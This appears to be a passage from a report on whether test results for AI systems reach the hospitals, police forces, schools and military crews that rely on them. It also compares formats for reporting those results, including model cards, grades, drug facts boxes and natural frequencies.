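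Recommendations from colleagues may also count for more than documents. One of the Northern Irish clinicians, a medical physicist, thought a lecture about AI probably wouldn't change a sceptic's mind, and that hearing from someone whose own centre had benefited would work better. A colleague's experience is a kind of local evaluation, but it comes from a different hospital, and colleagues whose tools failed may be less likely to talk about them.

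Switching to a better model also usually takes work. In an October 2026 survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70% of those replacements took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% took almost none. If a company keeps its current model after a rival model scores two points higher on a benchmark, an outsider can't tell whether the company never looked at the result or read it and correctly decided that the gain wasn't worth the work.

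Everson and colleagues come closest to linking testing with later decisions in hospitals. They counted how many of three practices (testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring in use) each hospital applied to most of its predictive models, and compared this with its plans for generative AI in 2024:

| Practices applied to most or all models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
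|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals with all three practices were more likely than those with one or two to be waiting to use generative AI. Among hospitals that already used it or planned to within a year, those with all three practices were 12 percentage points less likely than those with one to be using it already, after adjusting for other differences. Everson and colleagues suggest that careful testers want more evidence before they adopt something new.

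That is plausible, but the survey can't show that a test result delayed adoption, because the testing practices concern predictive models and the adoption decision concerns generative AI. For-profit hospitals could also account for part of the pattern. They test the most, yet only 6.5% of them already used generative AI, while 51% planned to within a year. If a few large chains made the same choice for all their hospitals, statistical adjustment might not remove their influence. In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, well above the 56% that had earlier been using it or planning to within a year. Richwine and colleagues cover what these hospitals use AI for and who supplies it, but not whether they tested it.

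Asking buyers what changed their minds may not work either. People in the CAIDX interviews found the purchasing process hard to reconstruct even when they had taken part in it, and staff at the same hospital sometimes disagreed about how it worked. Researchers could avoid relying on memory by asking a purchasing committee for a provisional decision before it sees the testing record and a final one afterwards, much as in the speed-dating experiments. Between the two decisions, they could ask a few factual questions, such as how many patients the vendor's test included, to check whether anyone had read the record.

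## Case reports from hospitals, police, schools and the military

Case reports sometimes show what an organisation did after learning a particular test result, because courts, regulators and journalists have gone back through the documents. Surveys can count the organisations that test their systems, but they rarely include this detail. In each of the four cases below, somebody knew something important about a system's performance, but it is an open question how far that knowledge reached the people who relied on the system.

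These cases can't show how often such information gets lost, because they are known only because something went wrong or people objected to a decision. If 1,000 schools buy a weapons scanner after reading only the vendor's summary and one of them has a stabbing, journalists will investigate that school and not the other 999. Under-reliance is even harder to find. If a hospital turns down a good sepsis alert because it distrusts vendors' figures, some patients may die who would have lived, but probably nobody will trace their deaths to that decision. Case reports therefore lean towards over-reliance, whatever the true balance is.

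### Hospitals: the 31 source attributes

American hospitals have recently had better access to vendors' test results than most deployers. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it offers. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include the tool's funding, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) wanted clinicians to be able to judge whether an algorithm was valid, safe and suitable. It reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

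The requirement ends on December 28, 2026, when a rule called HTI-5 takes effect (*Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the rule on October 26. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or meet the programme's requirements for managing their tools' risks. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still went ahead with this cut.

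ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. When it proposed the change in December 2025, it wrote that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever accessed a source attribute. It also had none that the requirement had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It had earlier forecast that hospitals would use the information to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years, but it concluded that such benefits weren't appearing.

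This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Opening a screen in a hospital's record software leaves no public trace, so public evidence might be missing even if thousands of people had done it. ONC also made its proposal less than a year after the requirement took effect, which left little time to study its effects. ONC's direct information came from software developers, who reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. They may well be right, and their report is consistent with the radiologist in the CAIDX interviews who assumed that somebody else had checked every tool. But the developers also bore the cost of the requirement, and they could probably count more easily than anyone else how often users opened the screens.

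Even an accurate count of how many people open the source attributes could mislead. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a ten-person committee that chooses its predictive tools. If the whole committee reads the source attributes and no clinician does, only 0.5% of potential readers have opened them, even though everyone who chose the tools has read them. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement, and some argued that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. The technical requirements give this argument some support. According to *Decision support interventions* (2024), an official guide for developers, software must let a limited set of users, identified by role, configure the tools, which suggests that the requirement was never only for bedside staff.

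California's attorney general made one of the most detailed objections in a February 2026 letter about an inquiry, begun in August 2022, into hospitals' use of commercial algorithms (California Department of Justice, 2026). Many hospitals told the department they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was unbiased, and that vendors kept important information about their models secret. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking how this affected bias.

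The letter also describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the country used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed. A high accuracy figure for predicting costs would not have revealed this problem, but a clear statement of what the tool predicted might have.

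The hospitals' answers suggest that they lacked information. They don't show whether hospitals used it once they had it, because the inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but respondents could sincerely say that without ever having opened a source attribute. Neither side has good evidence of how much people used the information, and ONC is removing the requirement before anyone has collected that evidence. The letter's proposal to revise the model cards if users find them difficult would at least have allowed more time to collect it.

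The developers had a better argument about fairness, since companies selling similar AI outside certified record software had no such duty. The savings are less persuasive, because the $1.55 billion estimate covers all of HTI-5, not just this change. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the HTI-5 rule, presents the whole package as a way to give developers more time for healthcare providers' needs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software developers, welcomed parts of the rule while still studying the details.

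Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals use purchase contracts to require vendors to provide information on the 31 attributes, and to provide it again whenever they update the model. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but an independent rural hospital has less bargaining power, and independent hospitals already do the least testing of their own.

Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often staff overturn a tool's outputs, and cites a Medicare pilot in which AI reviews requests to approve treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong in those cases, because a system that approves only the clearest requests and leaves the others to people would produce similar figures. But a deployer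 that keeps such records can see how many approvals depend on human reviewers, which no test before purchase could show.

### Police: known error rates and a reversed decision

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live cameras compare people walking past with a watchlist. Retrospective searches compare a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. In both, the software scores how similar two faces are and reports a possible match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

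London's early trials of live facial recognition produced two very different error rates for the same system. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. The Met put its error rate at about 0.1% because it divided the mistakes by all the faces the cameras had scanned. Both calculations are legitimate, but an officer about to stop someone needs to know what share of matches are correct, which the 0.1% figure doesn't measure.

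In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its legal duty to consider equality, partly because it had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court accepted that the refusal was understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from checking.

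South Wales Police and the Met then had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test the software with about 400 volunteers. The laboratory reported in March 2023 that, at a threshold of 0.6, live cameras recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, they falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant ethnic difference in false matches at 0.6 or above, but at lower thresholds Black people were more likely to be falsely matched, so the police knew which settings to avoid.

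The Met has since used a threshold of 0.64. In the year to September 2025, it reported ten false alerts from about 3 million faces, far fewer than one in 6,000. However, eight of the ten involved Black people. The Met considered the number too small to draw conclusions from, but chance isn't a very good explanation. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, the probability that eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people is only about 1%. The make-up of the watchlist might explain some of the difference, since people are more likely to be mistaken for someone who looks like them.

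The police handled the results for the national database very differently. *The Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reconstructed the sequence from police documents in December 2025:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Police leaders learned from a Home Office-commissioned review by the laboratory that false matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. |
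| October 2024 | The council reversed its decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. |
| December 2025 | The Home Office published test results showing large differences between ethnic groups. |

Police leaders therefore knew about the problem for about 15 months before the public did. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, said nobody had told it, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police and crime commissioners, the locally elected officials who oversee the forces, complained that those responsible had not shared the findings with affected communities or other leading policing bodies.

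The laboratory's figures show how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a match anyway. The last column gives the share of matches that would be correct under two assumptions, that a fifth of the people whom the police search for are in the database, and that the software finds 90% of them in every group:

| Group | Searches with a false match | Matches that would be correct |
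|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% | 99.8% |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 85% |
| Black people | 5.5% | 80% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 69% |

The laboratory measured these rates at one setting, so they may not apply to every search. But an officer who knew only the average would trust matches for Black women far too much.

Police leaders responded quickly to the test, and the forces' complaint had some substance, because the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Whether restoring the old threshold was reasonable depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. If half were correct, forces were losing about 21 good leads in every 100 searches, but if only one in 20 were, they were losing about two. A count of possible matches doesn't show how many are correct, so it was a poor basis for the decision.

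The police could also argue that a match is only a lead, which trained staff examine before anyone acts. This justifies a lower threshold if the staff catch most of the errors. But software that searches millions of photographs tends to return people who closely resemble the person being sought, and people find those mistakes the hardest to spot.

In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests. It also asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use facial recognition. The test results will be useful only if forces run the algorithm at a setting the laboratory tested.

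### Schools: two versions of a test report

Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. Pupils can keep their bags on, so queues should be shorter than with ordinary metal detectors. By 2024 more than 800 American schools had them.

Evolv's case to buyers included a third-party evaluation by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi. The public version of the report was favourable. The BBC and IPVM, a security industry publication, later obtained a fuller version. According to that version, the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. IPVM also reported that Evolv had helped edit the public version. Evolv argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers.

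That is a reasonable argument against putting the figure on a website, but not against giving it to a school in confidence. The test was small, and 10 misses in 24 attempts gives a 95% interval of about 25% to 61% for the miss rate. Even at the low end, the scanner would miss about one large knife in four. A school worried about knives would want to know that before it signed a contract.

The school district in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for its 13 schools in 2022 for about $3.7 million. On October 31 that year, a pupil carried a large knife through a scanner at Proctor High School and stabbed another pupil several times. The victim survived. The district had already had one warning, when a police officer walked through a scanner with his gun without setting it off. After the stabbing, the district replaced the high school's scanners with ordinary metal detectors but kept the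 Evolv scanners in its other schools.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Evolv for allegedly making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. According to the FTC, school staff turned up the sensitivity after the stabbing to catch more knives, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would make about 500 needless bag searches every morning, and the scanners would lose the speed that had made them attractive. A buyer therefore needed to know how many knives the scanner caught and how many false alarms it raised at the same setting.

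Evolv settled more than two years after Utica's purchase, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement banned it from making unsupported claims about its scanners' performance and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but did not include a fine.

Evolv also announced that a UK government body had tested its scanner, but a private company, Metrix NDT, did the testing, using the government's specifications. Metrix NDT told the BBC that it would be wrong to say it had "validated" the system. A buyer who sees a third party named in a sales brochure should ask that party for the report.

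Regulators have challenged accuracy figures for two other products. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after finding that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The figure should have prompted questions anyway, because showing with 95% confidence that severe hallucinations are that rare requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding none. The California Department of Justice cites the settlement as evidence that developers sometimes misrepresent their products. A mandatory model card would also be unreliable if its figures were wrong. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as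 98% accurate when independent tests found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado had described its training data as varied, but according to the FTC the model had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing. If a tenth of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, about 84% of its flags would be correct at 98% accuracy, but only 11% at 53%.

### The military: test results that did not reach the crews

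The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it twice misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile. On March 23 it classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and a Patriot unit shot the aircraft down, killing its two crew. On April 2 it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed the pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar without injuring anyone.

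A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reported that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot did not fire on about 99.995% of friendly flights, but 2 of the 11 targets it did fire on were friendly. (The percentage is approximate because some flights never came near a Patriot unit and others passed several.) This is the base-rate problem of the hospital ward in an extreme form, since almost everything in the sky was friendly.

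John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for many years and studied the shootings for the Army. He reported that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it was tracking. The Army did not adequately fix the problem in later software or include it in crews' training, tactics and standard procedures. Crews learned instead to react quickly and trust the system. The task force likewise found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

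In Hawley's view, Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War made this worse. The Army eventually claimed success against 70% of the missiles engaged over Saudi Arabia and 40% of those over Israel, but congressional auditors found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements. A crew in 2003 would therefore have known about Patriot's claimed success, which was largely unproven, but probably wouldn't have known about a fault that testers had found.

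Knowing about the fault might not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had very little time to decide. When failing to fire may mean death, even a doubtful classification can justify firing. The British inquiry found other causes, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles and a fault in the equipment the Tornado used to identify itself as friendly. The test results would have been more useful weeks earlier, when commanders could have decided how much to automate and when to require crews to seek confirmation before firing.

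Hawley's account also benefits from hindsight. Tests of a complicated weapon turn up many faults, and after an accident it's easy to pick out the one that mattered. Still, his criticism doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen these particular shootings. The testers knew of a type of error that could kill friendly pilots, and the crews were the last people able to stop it.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires realistic tests and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It also requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. In December 2024 the department added a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Razin and Alexander make calibrated trust itself the goal for military testers.

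These requirements would oblige the Army to tell crews about a fault like Patriot's, but the crews might not act differently as a result. Testers could learn more from an exercise than from asking crews how much they trust the system. They could include targets that the system is known to misclassify, without telling the crews which ones, and count how often the crews hold fire. The exercise would also need real threats that the system classifies correctly, since a crew that never fired would otherwise get a perfect score.

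## Reporting formats for deployers who are not experts

Test results don't help people who can't understand them. A hospital, for example, may have a vendor's full validation report but nobody trained to read it. Designers have proposed many shorter or plainer formats for such readers, but researchers have mostly tested whether people like or understand these formats, not whether people then rely on a system appropriately. The strongest evidence on how to present test results comes from medicine, where researchers have run randomised trials of ways to describe drugs and diagnostic tests.

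### Cards and labels for AI systems

The main designs differ in what they give a reader, who fills them in and how much testing they have had:

| Format | What a reader gets | Who fills it in | Published test on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive model card | A plain summary of a model, with boxes for trying out new cases | The developer, with software that calculates results for subgroups | Interviews with 10 experts and 20 non-experts |
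| Colour-graded label | An overall rating, and coloured symbols for accuracy, speed, robustness and energy use | Software, from test results | Interviews with 16 people |
| Impact Assessment Card | One page on purpose, benefits, risks, accuracy and contacts | Usually the deployer | A writing task with 235 people |
| Model Facts label | One page on a clinical tool's results, directions and warnings | The team that builds or introduces the tool | None known |
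| AILuminate grade | One of five grades for how rarely a chatbot gives harmful answers | MLCommons, the consortium that runs the test | None known |
| Evaluation Cards, summary view | What a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use | Software, mostly from existing documents | Interviews with 12 people |

An ordinary model card can leave a non-expert unsure what the model is for. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts read the card of a model that labels text as positive or negative. Almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook a dataset for the model.

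The analysts then tried a redesigned card with a plain summary, definitions, warnings about small samples and a box for testing their own sentences. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Clearer wording and layout accounted for some of this, so they could improve a card without interactive features too. However, everyone saw the old card first, so familiarity with the model may explain some of the benefit. Nobody had to decide whether to use the model, so the interviews measured understanding and satisfaction but not reliance.

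Letting people try their own cases is useful, but it can mislead them if they try only a few. If a model is right 70% of the time, someone who types in five sentences will see five correct answers about one time in six. They would learn much more by uploading a few hundred of their own cases, which the design also allowed. Sample sizes matter for the same reason. One of the experts first thought the model did well on a particular subgroup, but changed their mind after noticing how few cases the figure came from.

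*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that collected opinions and also set a writing task. Each of the 235 participants wrote two emails recommending or opposing an AI system, one using a one-page card and the other using a longer report. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates.

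| | Email quality out of 5 (report / card) | Average time (report / card) | Usability out of 100 (report / card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 / 3.53 | 7 min 40 s / 6 min 5 s | 59 / 67 |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 / 3.59 | 9 min 55 s / 7 min 24 s | 58 / 69 |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 / 2.92 | 6 min 34 s / 5 min 26 s | 49 / 63 |

Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. The gain in quality is large, but the scoring may have favoured the card. Emails scored well if they were specific to the system and covered topics such as risks and how to reduce them, which the card sets out under headings. The researchers also let participants choose what to recommend, so a well-argued email in favour of a bad system would have scored highly. The experiment is good evidence that a short document helps people find arguments quickly,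 but it doesn't show that they reach better decisions.

Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy. Lower trust is appropriate if the system is weak.

In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed the Model Facts label for clinical tools, using a sepsis model as their example. It gives directions and warnings as well as results, which makes it the closest of these designs to what a nurse needs. Their paper did not test the label, so it is unknown whether clinicians who read it make better decisions.

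Evaluation Cards, whose database supplied the large audit of published scores, have a research view and a plainer summary view. The summary view has three fixed notes on each benchmark, headed "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". Where a test setting is missing, it includes a sentence explaining that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists while developing the cards. The interviewees' comments were generally positive, and one was impressed by how much time the cards saved. Systematic usability tests have not yet been done. The notes describe the benchmark, so a deployer still has to work out whether it resembles their own task.

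Some other recent formats are mainly for specialists. STREAM sets out what developers should disclose about tests for dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. Eval Factsheets is a structured questionnaire about how an evaluation works. NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, is guidance for people who run automated benchmark tests of language models. These formats can still help a hospital indirectly, because whoever writes a plain summary needs a complete technical report to work from.

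### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act will make some of this information compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that deployers can understand. Among other things, they must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
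- the accuracy that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, and known circumstances that may affect it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people, and relevant facts about the training and test data
- how to interpret the output and how people should oversee the system

Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

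The most useful of these requirements is to state the accuracy a deployer can expect, because it makes the provider consider performance beyond the test. But Article 13 sets no length or layout, and it doesn't explicitly require the number of test cases or the share of flags that will be right at the deployer's own base rate. A provider could probably comply with a long manual that few people read. Article 26 also doesn't explicitly require deployers to measure a system's accuracy on their own cases before using it.

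None of these duties applies yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation has postponed them. For systems in eight listed areas, including employment, education and policing, they now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, they start in August 2028. Under the Act as first passed, that group includes many medical devices, so the later date may apply to hospitals. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also says the Act takes full effect in 2028.

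Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendment has only bought time. Providers could use that time to test draft instructions on real deployers. Some deployers will have to write instructions themselves. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer that puts somebody else's system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's obligations. This could apply to a company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

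### Trials of the drug facts box

A drug facts box is a one-page table showing what happened to people who took a drug and to people who didn't, with benefits and side effects together. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested it in two randomised trials published in 2009. Participants saw advertisements for two drugs. One group's came with facts boxes and the other's with the usual small print, which lists side effects but doesn't give figures for how well a drug works.

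Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report in *The Drug Facts Box* that 68% of people with the boxes in the first trial chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those without. The difference of 37 points has a 95% interval of about 25 to 49, based on groups of 109 and 122 people. The second trial concerned drugs for preventing heart disease and had 219 participants, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 72% of people with the boxes correctly identified how much a drug lowered the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without. In the group without boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

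The heartburn trial is better evidence than we have for any of the AI formats, because people had to choose and one choice was objectively better. However, the boxes contained facts that the other group never saw, so the trial can't separate the effect of the table format from the effect of the extra facts.

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, measured understanding separately from trust and decisions. They gave 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccination, either in a table or in text. People with the table answered 79.6% of questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for people with the text, and the benefit appeared at every level of education and numeracy. The table made no detectable difference to whether people trusted the information or would recommend the treatment. Neither treatment was clearly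 right or wrong, so the lack of a difference doesn't mean the table failed.

Comparing the trials suggests that most of the improvement in choosing a heartburn drug came from the figures, with a smaller contribution from the layout. A vendor that leaves out sensitivity and specificity can't make up for it with good design.

Brick and colleagues also asked the questions again about six weeks later, without showing the facts. Both groups averaged only about 0.1 correct answers on the four questions that needed an exact number. A nurse who reads a testing record once during training is therefore unlikely to remember its figures on the ward, and a hospital would do better to show those figures next to the tool's output.

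Short caveats can also change decisions. In a later trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin added brief explanations to the boxes. Among people who read about the uncertain safety of newly approved drugs, 53% chose an older drug that worked equally well, compared with 34% of those who didn't see the explanation. Another explanation was about drugs shown only to improve a measurement such as cholesterol. Of the people who read it, 71% chose a drug that prevented heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who didn't. A benchmark score is a similar stand-in for what a buyer wants, so a sentence pointing this out may be worth including.

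Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for facts boxes is. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, concludes that the box improves decisions. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information gave no clear recommendation because it could include only two small trials. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest, as founders of a company that produced such boxes. The trial by Brick and colleagues gives more reliable evidence on the effect of layout, because they fixed their methods in advance and gave both groups the same facts.

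### Natural frequencies

Readers of a drug facts box only have to look up a number. But a hospital that knows a tool's sensitivity and specificity has to combine them with its own base rate to work out how likely a flagged patient is to have the condition, and most people find this very hard with percentages. Natural frequencies make it easier by giving the figures as counts from one group of patients. For example, of 1,000 patients, 30 have a condition, and the tool flags 27 of those 30.

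In the 1990s, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors a set of diagnostic problems. The doctors solved 10% of those expressed in probabilities and 46% of those expressed in natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs covered 35 articles and found that people solved an average of 4% and 24%, respectively. Natural frequencies help a great deal, but about three-quarters of the answers in that format were still wrong. The writer of a testing record should therefore calculate the final figure where possible, so that readers don't have to work it out from the counts.

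This may explain an apparent conflict with the drug facts box research. In another trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that readers did as well with percentages alone as with percentages and frequencies together, and sometimes better. Those readers didn't have to calculate anything. Natural frequencies seem to matter most when people must combine several figures. If the record already gives the answer, "22% of flags are right" may work as well as "27 of 124".

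Readers can also misunderstand frequencies. In Brick and colleagues' trial, about 8% of the people who left comments wrote about the sample size, and many of them thought "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" was the number of people studied. A record that describes 1,000 imaginary patients should therefore give the number of real patients the vendor tested separately.

### What carries over to AI

These trials tested how people read numbers, and there is little reason to think that people read numbers about software differently. Tables, finished calculations and short caveats should therefore work in reports on AI systems too. Other features of drugs have no close equivalent in AI systems.

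A vendor may update an AI model every few months, whereas a drug's chemical composition stays the same for years. A record for an AI system therefore has to name the version tested, and somebody has to replace the record when the version changes. A drug also has a limited number of approved uses, and each gets its own box. A chatbot has too many possible uses for anyone to write a record for each, but a hospital can write one record for summarising discharge letters and another for answering patients' questions, even if the same chatbot does both.

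A drug facts box can give every reader the same table, but the share of a diagnostic tool's flags that are correct depends on how common the condition is among each hospital's patients. The vendor therefore has to leave that figure blank for the hospital to fill in, or provide a simple calculator.

The figures in the boxes came mainly from reviews by FDA staff, who don't sell the drugs. An AI vendor usually supplies its own figures, and a clear table could make bad ones more persuasive. For example, Pieces Technologies advertised a hallucination rate that would have been easy to understand, but the rate was disputed.

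The trials also studied members of the public making one hypothetical choice, whereas a nurse sees a tool's outputs every day. The speed-dating experiments suggest that seeing those outputs soon outweighs a stated figure, so even a clear record may influence the purchase more than it influences daily use.

### The dispute over a single grade

Some designers go further than a one-page table and reduce the results to a grade. The argument for grades is that people will read them. A buyer can compare ten products by grade in a minute, but few will study ten system cards.

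In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people labels for two image-recognition models, in the style of the EU's energy labels. Interviewees made more than 50 comments about benefits for decisions, and one said the label let him decide immediately. But 20 comments showed confusion about how the overall score combined its parts, and 14 showed confusion about the colours or relative scoring. One interviewee thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely made things up, but it measured resistance to deliberately altered images.

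The 16 interviewees probably found the labels easier than most buyers would, because 11 had trained models. Five had also worked with at least one of the researchers, which may have made their feedback more favorable. The interviews recorded impressions and did not test whether the labels led to better choices.

The labels seemed to influence what people cared about. Interviewees paid more attention to energy use after seeing it on a label than they had when discussing AI in general. If a label omits false alarms, buyers may not think to ask about them.

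The AILuminate grades measure safety instead of accuracy. In the first version, from December 2024, MLCommons sends a chatbot about 12,000 private prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, and AI models judge whether the answers break MLCommons' rules. The top grade, Excellent, requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers. The other grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference built from two small open models. A chatbot is graded Good if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference. If the reference broke the rules in 4% of answers, a Good chatbot could break them in 2% to 6%.

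An overall grade can also hide which hazards the violations involve. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 240 of 12,000 answers, or 2%, and the test has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. There could be 20 violations for every hazard, or all 240 could concern self-harm, a rate of 24% for that hazard. A helpline for teenagers needs to know which is true, and it could find out because MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, but only if it looked past the overall grade.

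Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no letter grades or pass marks. Their aim is to show readers what a report contains and omits, and to leave the judgement to them. The strongest reason for this caution is that the best product can depend on the deployer. Suppose that a body grades clinical tools by the average of their sensitivity and specificity, and that two tools get the same grade. As in the earlier example, a false flag loses a quarter of what a genuine flag gains:

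| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Average, which sets the grade | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients where 30% have the condition | 250 | 231 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients where 3% have the condition | −20 | 12 |

The hospital with many cases should choose X. At the hospital with few cases, X is worse than having no tool and Y is modestly useful, so no single grade could be right for both hospitals.

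A grade is still useful for shortlisting products, particularly if it covers something that varies little between deployers, but an operator can't use it to decide how far to rely on an output. A grading body could reduce the harm by grading tools for a named use and a stated base rate, and by printing the main caveat next to the grade, as the summary view of Evaluation Cards does for benchmarks. Supporters of grades are right that a longer record helps nobody if it goes unread, and no experiment has yet compared grades with longer records on real buyers.

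### A worked record

This example uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital where 3% of patients have the condition. The vendor's study is invented. The last column gives the support for each line and wouldn't appear in the record.

| Heading | Text of the record | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Version 2.1. Flags adult inpatients who may have the condition. | Inference, from interviews about model cards |
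| Results | Of 1,000 patients here, expect 30 to have the condition. The tool flags 27 of them and misses 3. It wrongly flags 97 others. | Trials of natural frequencies |
| Meaning of a flag | 27 of 124 flags are right (22%). | Inference, from the errors people still make with natural frequencies |
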